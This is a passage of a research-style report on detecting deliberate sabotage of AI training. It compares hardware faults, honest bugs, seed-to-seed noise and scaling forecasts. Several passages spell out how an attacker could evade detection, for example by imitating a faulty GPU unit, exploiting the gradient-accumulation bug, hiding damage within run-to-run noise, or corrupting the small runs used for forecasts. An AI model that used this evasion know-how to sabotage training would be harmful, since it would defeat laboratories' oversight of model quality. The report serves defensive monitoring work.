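Xia, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *TrainSDC*, compared the effects of errors at different locations inside the model in more detail. In attention, the match between a token's query and an earlier token's key determines how much the later token draws on the earlier one, and the values carry the content. The researchers corrupted 100,000 numbers at a time in 1 percent of training steps, using two models with about 130 million parameters each. Errors in the values or the feed-forward blocks caused large jumps in the loss that later faded. Errors in the queries and keys barely changed the loss at first but left the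 largest deviation at the end. Location mattered much less for errors in the backward pass.

This seems to conflict with Altenbernd and colleagues' finding that forward-pass errors did little lasting harm. But they confined their faults to a small part of the chip, so the experiments involved very different amounts of error. Forward-pass errors may have to be widespread or persistent to matter.

Xia and colleagues then protected each part differently. They calculated queries and keys twice and compared the results. To catch most other forward-pass errors, they checked whether one worker's numbers grew unusually fast compared with the other workers'. For the backward pass, they multiplied the loss by $2^{15}$ and divided the gradients by the same number before the update. This leaves the update unchanged but turns many zeros in the exponents into ones, so a flipped bit more often shrinks a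 gradient than inflates it.

The protection slowed training by 1.65 percent on a Llama model with 1 billion parameters and by 6.76 percent on a Qwen model with 0.6 billion. Under heavy corruption, unprotected training broke down, while protected training ended within 0.0007 of the normal loss. As in the earlier study, the repeated steps ran without faults. The comparison between workers raised one false alarm in 1,628 clean steps. If that rate held, a run of a million steps would have about 600 false alarms. That would add little computation if each alarm only repeated a step, but it would be far too many if each one started a security investigation.

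### Telling random faults from chosen ones

These studies show how natural faults behave, which helps detect some kinds of interference. None of them compared natural faults with sabotage designed to resemble them.

Rerunning a failed job mainly helps distinguish faulty chips from buggy code. Zheng and colleagues describe a job that engineers ran ten times from the same checkpoint. The loss spiked in six of the runs, often at different steps, and the other four ran normally. The engineers suspected hardware, because a bug in the code would usually fail at the same point. But malicious code could also act at random intervals. Some naturally defective GPUs fail in every replay and others only once in 100 million, so neither a fault that always returns nor one that rarely does is good evidence of an attacker.

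Engineers can learn more from the location of the errors. Lei and colleagues traced one fault to a single execution unit, number 94, inside a GPU. The wrong results formed a regular grid, mostly with four wrong values in a row. A defective unit corrupts whatever work runs on it, so its errors should stay with the chip when engineers move the job. If the errors instead follow the queries and keys of one layer from machine to machine, the cause is probably in the software or data. An attacker who had read *TrainSDC* would have a reason to target those queries and keys. But an attacker could also imitate a bad chip. The engineers found unit 94 by having their program read the unit's number, and malicious code could do the same and corrupt only the work done there.

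The number of affected machines is the most useful clue when it is large. At ByteDance's rate of 13 bad GPUs in 35 million GPU-hours, operators of a 10,000-GPU cluster should find three new ones on the same day only about once in 25 years, if the faults are independent. Such a day would be a strong reason to look for a shared cause, though that cause could still be innocent, such as new training code that exposes several dormant defects at once. ByteDance's detector also once raised an alarm over a software bug that wrote data to the wrong part of memory. A small number of affected machines doesn't rule out tampering, because an attacker who tampered with only one server would produce the same pattern that Meta saw on its seven bad servers.

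Comparing machines can't reveal an error that all of them share. Zheng and colleagues assume that at least one copy of the job is healthy, which is reasonable for rare, independent defects. That assumption would be wrong if malware altered the same calculation on every server, as a tool like fast16 might. Meta's comparison of checkpoints has the same weakness. Comparing results with values calculated earlier and stored out of the attacker's reach would be safer, though an attacker could still corrupt only real training and leave the test calculations correct.

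Testing a model on different hardware from the machines that trained it can also reveal damage, though it doesn't show whether anyone intended it. Deutsch, Ulitzsch and colleagues (2025), in *ML Accelerator Reliability*, simulated a permanently stuck bit while training an image classifier. Its training accuracy looked normal, but once they removed the fault, its accuracy on new images was very poor. They suspect that the model had adapted to the faulty chip.

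The hardest case is an error that occurs intermittently on one server and stops when engineers remove the machine. These experiments can't show whether the chip wore out or someone altered its firmware. Reinstalling the firmware and waiting for the error to return is a weak test, because a hardware fault can also disappear temporarily. Lei and colleagues rebooted a GPU with a real memory fault, and it passed every diagnostic test but failed again a month later. To identify the cause, the laboratory would have to inspect the firmware and the chip directly.

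## Reports of software bugs that ran unnoticed

Like a defective chip, a programming error can degrade a model without anyone noticing. It looks more like sabotage than a chip defect does, because a person wrote the faulty code and could have done so on purpose. Engineers have published several accounts of how an honest error went unnoticed and what eventually exposed it.

### Training bugs behind a normal loss curve

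SmolLM3's seed bug, which left the new model behind its smaller predecessor, has the clearest proof of its cause. Hugging Face's team noticed the gap after about two days of training. It had already tested almost every other change, so it suspected the code that split each layer over two chips. To check, it trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model, small enough for one chip, with and without the split. The split version consistently had a higher loss and lower benchmark scores. The team compared the two versions' weights and found that both halves of each layer shared a random seed. Once each half had its own seed, the two versions matched. The team fixed the bug within a day of noticing the gap.

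If nobody had noticed the bug, the new model would probably have performed about as well as the old one and cost almost twice as much to train. The fix only added each chip's number to the seed. An investigator couldn't have told from the faulty line whether a programmer forgot that number or left it out on purpose. The code's version history might have helped, because deleting a working line is more suspicious than never having written it.

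*Training with Confidence* (Jiang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) describes a bug in BLOOM's training that didn't disturb the loss. BLOOM's engineers split most layers over several GPUs, but each GPU kept a full copy of the small normalization layers, and these copies should have stayed identical. A new optimizer in DeepSpeed, a public training library, clipped these layers' gradients only on the first GPU, so the copies received different updates and drifted apart.

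The damage would have appeared only when someone merged the copies into a single model. When Jiang and colleagues reproduced the bug in a small model, merging raised the loss on test text by 2.7 percent after 2,000 steps and by 4.7 percent after 4,000. BLOOM's developers found the bug by luck after ten days, while investigating a different error. The repair took another nine days according to the paper, but slides by Jiang and colleagues give four days for diagnosis and repair.

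An ordinary coding mistake could explain why the bug affected only these layers. The engineers hadn't split them, so the optimizer had to treat them differently from the rest, and such special cases are easy to get wrong in new code. A suspicious investigator might have thought that someone had chosen the layers carefully, because they held less than 1 percent of the model's weights. But the bug would also have affected other DeepSpeed users with the same setup, which makes a targeted attack on BLOOM less likely.

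Benchmarks can also miss bugs. When the SmolLM3 team was turning its model into a chat assistant, an early version got reasonable scores but ignored instructions to act like a pirate. The data-processing code had removed from the training examples every system message, the text that tells a model what role to play. The team discovered this only by chatting with the model.

### Errors in shared libraries

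Some bugs sit in libraries that thousands of people use. One of them concerned gradient accumulation, a method for imitating a large batch on a GPU with too little memory. The software processes the batch in parts, adds up the gradients and updates the model once. If part $j$ has a total loss of $L_j$ over $m_j$ tokens and there are $G$ parts, the correct average is

$$\frac{L_1+\dots+L_G}{m_1+\dots+m_G}$$

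Common libraries instead averaged each part separately and then took the average of those averages:

$$\frac{1}{G}\left(\frac{L_1}{m_1}+\dots+\frac{L_G}{m_G}\right)$$

Suppose one part has 10 tokens with an average loss of 3 and another has 90 tokens with an average loss of 1. The correct result is 1.2, but the faulty formula gives 2. It also gives each token in the short part nine times as much influence on the model as each token in the long part.

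Processing the examples for an update in parts should give the same result as processing them all at once. A researcher reported in 2021 that it didn't, and another rediscovered the discrepancy in October 2024. Daniel and Michael Han (2024), in *Bugs in LLM Training*, then confirmed it by processing 16 examples per update in different ways, from all at once to one at a time. The loss rose with the number of parts. More precise arithmetic hadn't removed the effect, which was evidence against the popular theory that rounding caused it. When the Hans removed the division by the number of tokens, all the loss curves coincided, so the division had to be the cause.

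They wrote that the bug harmed everyone's training, including pretraining. But the two averages in their formulas are equal whenever every part has the same number of tokens, and engineers usually pack pretraining text into sequences of equal length. The error should therefore mainly have affected fine-tuning on texts of different lengths.

An investigator would have had little reason to suspect the libraries' programmers of attacking any particular laboratory. But after 2021, an insider who knew about the bug could have used it without writing any bad code, by splitting batches into many parts. Limited memory would have been a good reason for that setting.

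OpenAI's engineers found another library error while training GPT-4.5. *GPT-4.5*, a page of notes on a discussion among OpenAI staff, quotes one of them describing a crash that happened once every hundred or thousand steps and was "very easy to dismiss". The engineers mostly used their own GPU programs but fell back on standard PyTorch operations in rare cases where speed didn't matter. Weights & Biases' *OpenAI opens up about Pre-training GPT-4.5* attributes the problem to a fallback involving `torch.sum`, PyTorch's function for adding numbers, but describes silent calculation errors instead of crashes. If the two accounts concern the same bug, it may have caused both the crashes and the silent errors.

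The staff quotes show why a team might give up on such a bug, though they don't give the time to discovery. Asked how often something had looked really bad and then turned out to be fine, one staff member said about half the time. A saboteur would want a fault to be in rarely used code because ordinary tests seldom run it. Accidental bugs survive there for the same reason, so location alone is weak evidence of intent.

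### When users notice first

In spring 2026, users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, complained that its answers had gotten worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the decline to three separate changes, only one of which was a coding error.

| Change | Introduced | Reversed or fixed | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less reasoning by default, to shorten delays | 4 March | 7 April | 34 |
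| Bug that repeatedly deleted earlier reasoning | 26 March | 10 April | 15 |
| Instruction to give shorter answers | 16 April | 20 April | 4 |

The bug came from an attempt to save users money. If someone returned to a session after more than an hour, the software was supposed to clear Claude's old reasoning once. Instead it did so on every turn from then on, and Claude became forgetful and repetitive. The faulty code passed several human and automated reviews and multiple kinds of tests. The bug was hard to reproduce because it affected only sessions that had been idle, and an unrelated display change suppressed it in most of Anthropic's own sessions. Confirming the cause took more than a week.

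The three changes affected different users at different times, so together they looked like a vague, inconsistent decline. Anthropic couldn't at first distinguish the complaints from normal variation in feedback, and its standard evaluations showed no problem. A broader evaluation later showed that the instruction to give shorter answers had caused a 3 percent drop. The engineers measured this by removing lines of the instructions one at a time, much as the SmolLM3 team had isolated the split.

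Many users suspected bad faith. Fortune (2026) reported that some felt "gaslit" by the company, and that others didn't believe its explanation covered every problem. Two of the changes were deliberate, but Anthropic had made them to reduce delays and wordiness. Showing only that someone deliberately approved a change that turned out to be harmful would therefore prove little about sabotage. A saboteur could give the same reasons, so it is more useful to find out whether tests before release showed the harm and who saw the results.

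Automated review may find such bugs sooner. When Anthropic gave two of its models the faulty code along with related code, Claude Opus 4.7 found the bug and Opus 4.6 didn't. However, engineers already knew this code was faulty, so the test doesn't show how often Opus 4.7 would wrongly flag good code.

### Rules that correct training obeys

Jiang and colleagues built a tool called TrainCheck to catch silent errors without waiting for the model to get worse. They first collected 88 such errors with known causes, mostly from public bug reports. User code and training frameworks each accounted for 32 percent, mathematical operations and hardware for 12 percent each, and compilers for 8 percent. These categories are finer than ByteDance's two, user code and infrastructure, but public bug reports naturally contain more software errors than broken chips.

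TrainCheck learns rules from programs that work. It records which functions a program calls and how the model and optimizer change, then uses these recordings to fill in five rule templates. For example, one template requires two values to be equal, and another requires an event to happen during a function call, such as the parameters changing during an optimizer step. TrainCheck checks each candidate rule against the recordings and looks for the conditions under which it holds. If it can't find any, it discards the rule.

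These conditions matter for a bug like BLOOM's because a rule that parameters must be the same on every GPU would be wrong for most of the model, where each GPU holds a different piece of the split layers. In the recordings, the rule failed 38 times for every time it held. A filter based on frequency would have discarded it, but TrainCheck kept it for the unsplit layers. TrainCheck learned the rule on two GPUs, and in a reproduction of the BLOOM bug it raised an alarm at the third training step, one step after clipping started.

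The researchers then tested the tool on 20 real errors, six of them from their original collection:

| Method | Errors detected |
|---|---|
| TrainCheck | 18 of 20 |
| Monitors of loss, accuracy and gradient norm, combined | 2 of 20 |
| Checks on the shapes of inputs and outputs | 1 of 20 |

TrainCheck caught all 18 errors within one step of their taking effect. Its reports identified the exact cause of ten and came close to the cause of the other eight. The ordinary monitors caught only two, both extreme cases in which the model had stopped learning. Jiang and Huang (2026) write in *Beyond Loss and Accuracy* that developers still rely on the kind of coarse, noisy signals these monitors track.

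TrainCheck missed a miscalculation that ended training too early and a bug that damaged saved checkpoints. It also found six previously unknown errors. On 63 programs without known bugs, its false-positive rate stayed below 2 percent when it had learned from five or six similar programs. In one case where a model wasn't learning, TrainCheck reported 52 violations that pointed to the bug, but also 48 irrelevant ones. Checking 100 rules usually slowed training by less than 2 percent.

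The main benefit for an investigator is having far fewer code changes to examine after an alarm at the third step than after a bad benchmark score ten days in. The alarm still wouldn't show whether the error was deliberate. The tool is also unlikely to catch some errors. It examines only Python code, and it compares fingerprints of the numbers instead of the numbers themselves, so it can't tell whether a value is unreasonably large. If the programs it learns from contain the same flaw as the program it checks, which could have happened with gradient accumulation before 2024, it may learn the flaw as normal behavior.

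### Sorting crashes in bulk

A laboratory can also learn a lot by examining many failures together. *Core dump epidemiology* (Bronson, 2026) describes an investigation at OpenAI into strange crashes of Rockset, a service that searches data for ChatGPT. Rockset isn't part of model training, but its crashes presented the same problem of mixed causes. In some crashes, a function finished and the program tried to continue at an empty address. In others, the stack pointer, which tracks the program's place in its working memory, was off by eight bytes. Ordinary code almost never causes either symptom.

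The engineers first studied a few core dumps, which are snapshots of a program's memory at the time of a crash. They assumed the crashes had one cause. They wrongly ruled out hardware because the crashes occurred in several regions and on several types of machine. They also wrongly ruled out the code that handles exceptions (a program's way of abandoning a task when something goes wrong), because some crashes had happened where the program used no exceptions.

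The engineers made progress when they had ChatGPT write a script to extract the key data from every production core dump of the previous year and sort the crashes by symptom. The crashes with a shifted pointer all came from one region, started on a clear date and never happened on virtual machines that had been running for a long time. The engineers traced these crashes to one physical server. Several weeks of stress tests failed to reproduce the fault, but the crashes stopped once the server was out of service.

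The other crashes occurred across many regions, and all of them happened during exception handling. With the bad server's crashes out of the way, the engineers found the cause in GNU libunwind, a public library. For about a ten-billionth of a second, the library left data where an interrupt from the operating system could overwrite it. Interrupts arrived about every hundredth of a second, so the chance of a collision during one exception was roughly

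$$\frac{10^{-10}}{10^{-2}}=10^{-8}$$

An overloaded server could produce 10,000 exceptions per second. At that rate it would crash about once every 10,000 seconds (just under three hours), which was more than enough to explain a dozen or more crashes a day across the service.

The bug was over 18 years old, so whoever wrote it wasn't trying to harm ChatGPT. It became visible only after OpenAI's engineers changed their interrupt-handling code to use more memory and the load increased. The engineers made that code change in good faith, but an insider who knew about the bug could have made the same change to trigger it.

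The evidence about the bad server is less conclusive. Bronson attributes those crashes to a processor that calculated incorrectly, which fits the pattern, but tampering with that server could also have produced crashes with a clear start date and a single location. The engineers learned where to look by sorting the failures, but if they had suspected an attack, they would still have had to examine the server itself.

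### Discovery times and the bugs nobody found

The published times range from two days to more than 18 years, but they don't all measure the same thing.

| Bug | Time | What the time covers | How it came to light |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3's seeds | about 2 days | start of the main run to discovery | comparison with an older model |
| BLOOM's clipping | 10 days | time undetected during training | luck, during another investigation |
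| Claude Code's deleted reasoning | 15 days | release to repair | user complaints |
| Gradient accumulation | about 3 years | first public report to repair | comparison of equivalent settings |
| GNU libunwind | over 18 years | first faulty version to discovery | a year of crashes, sorted by symptom |

SmolLM3's bug had existed for more than two days, because the same split had already affected the team's small experiments. The libunwind bug did no visible damage to OpenAI's service until 2026. A laboratory that wants to use such times as a baseline should record when the faulty code entered the system, when it began to do harm, when someone noticed and when someone understood the cause. People can be slow to notice a problem even when the evidence is on the screen. Jiang and colleagues mention that the loss of BloombergGPT, a language model for finance, stayed flat for seven days before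 its developers noticed.

Published cases also make discovery look faster than it is, because they leave out the bugs that nobody found. Suppose discovery takes $\theta$ days on average, follows an exponential distribution, and the team stops looking after $T$ days. The average time among the bugs it finds is then

$$\theta-\frac{T}{e^{T/\theta}-1}$$

If $\theta$ is 60 days and the project lasts 30, the team finds only 39 percent of its bugs, and it takes about 14 days on average to find those. Someone who read only the team's report would conclude that the team usually finds a bug in two weeks, when it actually misses most of them.

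The collection of 88 errors is selective for the same reason. Jiang and colleagues chose well-documented errors with clear causes, and many of the reports they examined were too incomplete or poorly understood to use. Only two of the 88 came from industrial reports on large training projects. Nobody can calculate from such a sample how many silent bugs a typical large run contains.

A laboratory could estimate what share of its bugs it misses by planting some. *torchtest2* (2026) evaluates testing tools this way, inserting silent bugs into healthy models and counting which tools detect them. Suppose a laboratory planted 20 bugs in copies of its training code and its staff found 12. If real bugs were equally hard to find, 30 known real bugs would imply about 50 in total, with 20 still undiscovered. Deliberate sabotage would probably be harder to find than planted or accidental bugs, since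 an attacker who knew the laboratory's tests could choose a bug that passes them.

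## How much identical training runs differ by chance

A hidden bug or a careful attacker may leave no trace except a finished model that is slightly worse than it should be. To notice this, a laboratory has to know how much its results vary by chance (its noise floor). The direct way to measure this is to train the same model several times.

Repeating a training run many times was easier when models were small. In 2021, Google researchers released MultiBERTs, 25 copies of BERT, a language model with only about 110 million parameters, trained with the same recipe but different random seeds. The studies below, mostly of much larger models, have three to eight runs per recipe, and one repeated only the last part of training.

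### Where the differences come from

A seed fixes the order of the training data as well as the initial parameters. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) separates the two effects in a model with 300 million parameters, using five runs for each condition. The final loss had a standard deviation of 0.0082 when both varied, 0.0076 when only the initial parameters varied, and 0.0072 when only the data order did. If the two effects were independent and simply added up, varying both would have given

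$$\sqrt{0.0076^2+0.0072^2}\approx 0.0105$$

Either source of randomness alone produced almost all of the variation. A small disturbance seems to be enough to make a run diverge, so a laboratory can't remove most of the noise by keeping the data order alone the same.

Reusing the same seed doesn't guarantee an identical result unless the software is deterministic. *Variance-Adaptive Muon* (2026) describes eight runs that the researchers repeated with the same seed and settings. The losses still differed by up to 0.0029.

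The amount of noise also depends on the training settings. *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining* (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on three different samples of text. The standard deviation of the loss was 0.0002 with a batch size of 32 and 0.0032 with a batch size of 256. The learning rate and the number of passes over the data also changed, so batch size may not explain the whole difference. Still, a laboratory that measured its noise floor with one setup could misjudge the noise in another by a factor of 15.

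### Four sets of repeated runs

The smallest spread comes from Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025), in *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*. They trained a 1.6-billion-parameter model on 160 billion tokens, but repeated only the last 10 percent of training, running it three times from the same checkpoint with a separate set of data each time. The three models averaged 55.7, 55.5 and 55.6 on ten benchmarks.

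In *Synthetic Pre-Pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior*, Yamaguchi, Inaba and colleagues (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter model on 21 billion tokens three times, with new initial parameters and a new data order each time, and got averages of 54.3, 54.0 and 54.5.

Results look much less stable in Part 4.1 of *Physics of Language Models* (Allen-Zhu, 2025), which includes a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on 100 billion tokens with eight different random seeds. Accuracy on some benchmarks varied by 2 to 4 points by chance alone, and the variation stayed large when the data order was the same. Perplexity and accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of common sense, varied less.

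The largest spread comes from fine-tuning. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (Kirouane and Petrocheilos, 2026) describes training a 36-billion-parameter model to reason in Greek with LoRA, a method that keeps the original parameters fixed and trains small additions to them. Three runs that differed only in their seed scored 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4 on a 1,000-question test. The researchers had spent weeks building new training data to improve the score, and every effect they had measured was smaller than the 7.7-point gap between these runs. Repeating the run invalidated five conclusions they had already written down.

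| Study | Model | Runs | What the runs repeated | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | 1.6B | 3 | last 10% of pretraining | standard deviation 0.1 points, average of ten tests |
| Yamaguchi and colleagues | 3B | 3 | all of pretraining | standard deviation 0.25 points, average of ten tests |
| Allen-Zhu | 1.3B | 8 | all of pretraining | swings of 2 to 4 points on single tests |
| Kirouane and Petrocheilos | 36B | 3 | fine-tuning | standard deviation 4.4 points, one combined test |

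Kirouane and Petrocheilos also compare this with sampling error, which is how much a score depends on the particular questions in the test. They put sampling error at ±3.4 points and the variation from training at roughly twice that. Papers that report one run with an error bar for the questions therefore leave out the larger source of uncertainty. But three runs give only a rough estimate, with a 95 percent confidence interval for the training standard deviation of 2.3 to 27.7 points. If ±3.4 is also a 95 percent margin, the variation from training could be anywhere from 1.3 to 16 times the sampling error.

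### Why the results disagree

Much of the disagreement disappears once averages and single tests are kept apart. If $k$ test scores vary independently with standard deviations $\sigma_1,\dots,\sigma_k$, their average has a standard deviation of

$$\frac{1}{k}\sqrt{\sigma_1^2+\dots+\sigma_k^2}$$

In Gao and colleagues' runs, the ten tests had standard deviations between 0.1 and 0.9 points. The formula gives a standard deviation of 0.16 points for the average of the ten, close to the 0.1 they observed. Yamaguchi and colleagues' models also differed more on single tests than on their average. They scored 79.7, 80.2 and 81.3 on BLiMP, a grammar test not included in that average.

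This makes the average good for detecting general damage but poor for detecting damage to a single skill. If an attacker lowered one of ten scores by 2 points, the average would fall by only 0.2.

Some of the noise comes from testing, not training. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) tested nine finished models 20 times each, changing only the random choices a model makes while writing its answers. The scores had standard deviations of 5 to 15 points. One of the noisiest tests was AIME'24, a mathematics competition with 30 questions, where each question counts for more than 3 points. A laboratory can reduce this noise without any new training by repeating the test and averaging the scores. Averaging 20 attempts would reduce a standard deviation of 15 points to about 3.4. Repeating the test would not have reduced the spread that Kirouane and Petrocheilos found, which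 came from training, because their models always chose the most likely next token.

Fine-tuning results are often noisy. *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds* (2025) reports a variance of 18.2 (a standard deviation of 4.3 points) across five seeds on its noisiest task. In *ParetoRSI-Gym* (2026), where AI agents did the research, most standard deviations were 1 to 3 points. These studies used different tests from the pretraining studies, so they don't prove that fine-tuning itself causes the noise.

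The measured variation also depends on how much of a run the researchers repeated. Gao and colleagues' three models shared 90 percent of their training, so 0.1 points is probably too low for complete reruns. Yamaguchi and colleagues repeated everything, but they averaged each score over six checkpoints from the second half of training. Averaging smooths out short-term fluctuations, so final scores alone could vary more.

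Finally, chance can make a run fail completely. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) describes training a small model with an ordinary recipe on eight seeds, of which only five converged. If three in eight runs normally fail, the first three will still all succeed about a quarter of the time, and a laboratory that had seen only those three would find the next failure very suspicious. The low Greek run also looks more like an occasional breakdown than ordinary scatter, because that model failed to put its answer on the requested final line 41 percent of the time, compared with 10 and 3 percent for the others. A standard deviation describes such breakdowns poorly, and the calculations below assume that they are rare.

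### How much damage repeated runs can reveal

Suppose a laboratory suspects that a change to its code has made its models worse. It can train one group of models with the change and another without it, then compare the average scores. The number of runs it needs in each group is about

$$n=2\left(\frac{(z_{\alpha/2}+z_\beta)\,\sigma}{\Delta}\right)^2$$

Here $\sigma$ is the standard deviation among identical runs, and $\Delta$ is the smallest loss of quality the laboratory wants to detect. The other two terms set the error rates. With $z_{\alpha/2}=1.96$, the test wrongly reports a difference in 5 percent of cases where there is none. With $z_\beta=0.84$, it detects a real difference of size $\Delta$ 80 percent of the time, which statisticians call a power of 80 percent. (Counts of crashes need different tests.)

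For Yamaguchi and colleagues' 3-billion-parameter model, $\sigma$ is about 0.25 points. Detecting a drop of 0.5 points then takes

$$n=2\left(\frac{2.8\times 0.25}{0.5}\right)^2\approx 4$$

runs in each group. A drop of 0.2 points takes about 25. With the standard deviation of 4.4 points from the Greek fine-tuning, the laboratory would need about 1,200 runs in each group to detect a drop of 0.5 points.

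The formula treats $\sigma$ as known. A laboratory that has to estimate $\sigma$ from the same few runs needs five or six in each group rather than four. The estimate of 0.25 points is also uncertain because it comes from only three runs. Its 95 percent confidence interval is about 0.13 to 1.6 points, so detecting a 0.5-point drop could take anywhere from 2 runs in each group to more than 150.

Using the same seeds in both groups might reduce the chance variation in a comparison. Yamaguchi and colleagues found that a short warm-up on artificial text raised the average by 1.9, 1.9 and 1.7 points in three seeds. The standard deviation of those gains is 0.12, compared with an expected 0.36 or so for differences between unrelated runs. If sharing seeds had no effect, three pairs would still agree this closely about one time in ten. The experiments with 300 million parameters suggest that runs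 with the same starting point can drift apart after a small change, so a laboratory should check that pairing works for its own models before relying on it.

In practice, a laboratory is more likely to have one new model and a few older ones. The question is then whether the new score is too low to be an ordinary result. If $n$ older runs have a mean of $\bar x$ and a standard deviation of $s$, a new run of the same kind should fall within

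$$\bar x\pm t\,s\sqrt{1+\frac1n}$$

95 percent of the time. The 1 under the root stands for the new run's own luck, and the $1/n$ for the uncertainty in the old average. The factor $t$ also makes up for the uncertainty in $s$, and for three old runs it is 4.30. With the 3-billion-parameter scores, the interval is

$$54.3\pm 4.30\times 0.25\times\sqrt{1+\tfrac13}\approx 54.3\pm 1.25$$

The new model would have to score below about 53.0 to stand out. More old runs would narrow the interval, but only up to a point:

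| Old runs | 95% interval around their average |
|---|---|
| 2 | ±3.9 points |
| 3 | ±1.25 points |
| 5 | ±0.77 points |
| 10 | ±0.60 points |
| 20 | ±0.54 points |
| unlimited | ±0.49 points |

These figures assume that $s$ stays at 0.25. Adding more old runs cannot lower the limit below 0.49 points, because there is still only one new run. With three old runs, a laboratory that looks only for drops in quality can lower the limit to about 0.85 points at the same false-alarm rate.

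A margin of 1.25 points could hide serious damage. When Gao and colleagues trained their model on 240 billion tokens instead of 160 billion, its average score rose by only 1.0 point. If the 3-billion-parameter model responded similarly, an attacker could waste a third of its training data and the result would usually still look normal.

The loss is less noisy. *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining* reports a standard deviation of 0.00075 at its best batch size, which gives an interval of ±0.004 with three old runs. The rounding errors that Chen and colleagues studied raised the loss by 0.01 to 0.02, which would be well outside that interval. At the noisiest batch size, the interval would be ±0.016, and the same increase might not stand out.

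But the loss doesn't reflect all kinds of damage. Gao and colleagues also trained a model with web addresses attached to its documents, and it scored 1.0 point higher than the standard model despite slightly worse perplexity. By contrast, *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) reports that models trained on repeated and paraphrased text follow a single curve relating loss to test scores. The loss may therefore be a good guide for some changes to the data and a poor one for others, so a laboratory needs to measure both loss and test scores.

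### Forecasts as a substitute for reruns

A laboratory is unlikely to train its largest model four times to check whether the first copy is damaged, and repetition is expensive even at modest sizes. In Part 4.2 of the same series, Allen-Zhu (2025) estimates that training an 8-billion-parameter model on a trillion tokens costs about \$100,000. Comparing two groups of four runs would therefore cost about \$800,000. Allen-Zhu instead trained each design at two or three learning rates, which also showed whether a result recurred in a second run.

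That study gives some reason for optimism about larger runs. At 1.3 billion parameters and 100 billion tokens, noise hid the benefit of a design change. At 1 to 2 trillion tokens, the change improved the average score by 0.8 to 1.5 points, and even the worst model with it beat the best one without it. However, the longer runs also used better data, and without repeated seeds we can't tell whether the noise shrank or the benefit grew.

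A laboratory can also train many small models and use them to forecast the large one. *Foundations of the Scaling Law* (2026) gives the usual formula for the loss at a computing budget $C$:

$$\hat L(C)=L_\infty+A\,C^{-\gamma}$$

$L_\infty$ is the loss that would remain with unlimited compute, and $A$ and $\gamma$ describe how quickly the rest of the loss shrinks as compute grows. The laboratory fits all three numbers to the small runs. If the large model's loss ends up well above the forecast, something may have gone wrong.

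Errors in the fit grow as the curve is extended further beyond the small runs. If the curve is right at the largest small run but $\gamma$ is off by 0.01, its prediction for the part of the loss above $L_\infty$ will be off by about 2 percent at 10 times that run's compute and about 6 percent at 300 times.

The best recent forecasts of training runs are very accurate. Marin publicly forecast the final loss of a model with 25 billion parameters and 600 billion training tokens, using runs with at most 1/300 of the computing power. The final loss was within 0.2 percent of the forecast, according to Marin's *About Delphi*. *Predict before you train* (2026) forecast five runs of particle physics models with up to 113 times the computing power of the runs used to fit the forecast. The average error was 0.26 percent and the largest was 0.66 percent.

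Predictions were less accurate in other tests. *Beyond the Log-Linear Frontier* (2026) uses 221 published runs with up to 4 billion parameters to predict larger ones. The average error was 1.34 percent with a standard power law and 0.79 percent with a more flexible curve. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* uses models with 14 and 30 million parameters to predict models with up to 600 million, and its typical error was about 8 percent.

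| Forecast | Basis | Target | Error in the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marin | runs with 300 times less computing | one 25B model | within 0.2% |
| *Predict before you train* | small particle-physics models | five runs, up to 113 times the computing | 0.26% on average, 0.66% at most |
| *Beyond the Log-Linear Frontier* | models up to 4B | larger models | 0.79% or 1.34% on average |
| *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* | 14M and 30M models | 60M to 600M models | about 8% |

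Gao and colleagues' longer run helps to show what these percentages mean. The extra 80 billion tokens lowered the perplexity from 13.2 to 12.9. Perplexity is $e$ raised to the power of the loss, so the loss fell by

$$\ln\frac{13.2}{12.9}\approx 0.023$$

or about 0.9 percent. An attacker who wasted a third of the data would thus raise the loss by roughly 0.9 percent. That would stand out if forecasts were reliably within 0.2 percent, but it would look ordinary if they were usually off by 1 percent. One accurate forecast doesn't establish that reliability. A laboratory needs a series of past forecasts, and with only three of them it faces the same wide interval as with three old runs.

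Forecasts of test performance can be much less accurate. *Beyond the Log-Linear Frontier* reports average forecast errors of about 6 to 22 percent, depending on the formula and the training data, for LAMBADA, a test in which the model supplies the last word of a passage. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) cites a survey by Li and colleagues, who found that scaling-law estimates were hard to reproduce and that those built from small models were unreliable. The recent successes suggest that a team can do much better with a carefully standardized recipe, but another team can't assume the same accuracy.

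The early part of a run can also be used to forecast the rest. In *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again* (2026), language models did this from the first 20 percent of a training run. In one example, Claude Opus 5 was off by 0.045 on average when given the loss curve and the run's settings, and by 0.58 when given only the loss curve. The model in that run had a single layer, so the example is weak evidence about large ones. An error of 0.045 is also about twice the damage from wasting a third of the data in the example above. And if someone had interfered from the start, the forecast would be based on a curve that already included the damage.

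Small runs have the same weakness if they use the same faulty code. SmolLM3's seed bug was present in the team's 3-billion-parameter ablations, so a forecast based on them would have included the damage, and the main run would have looked normal. An attacker could also sabotage only the small runs. The forecast would then be too pessimistic, and the large model could lose some quality and still meet it.

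Beating a forecast therefore doesn't rule out interference. In 2026, before training a model with 129 billion parameters, Marin published a forecast that its loss would be 2.252. *Marin preregistered the loss for a 1e23 FLOPs MoE run* (Liang, 2026) reports that the model did better. Nothing suggests that anyone tampered with that run. But if the model would have reached 2.23 without interference, an attacker could have raised the loss by 0.02, to 2.25, and the team would still have beaten its forecast.

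## How often research directions fail honestly

Forecasts and repeated runs can show that a model is worse than it should be, but they help less when a team spends three months on a method that never works. To judge whether someone deliberately steered the team toward that method, a laboratory would need to know how often sensible ideas fail when everyone is honest. There is little evidence on this, and each source defines failure differently.

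### Retests of published ideas

*Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?* (2021) retested more than 40 proposed changes to the transformer in one shared codebase, using a model of about 220 million parameters. Most brought no improvement. The paper suggests that many changes help only in the setting where their inventors tried them, or depend on details of the original code.

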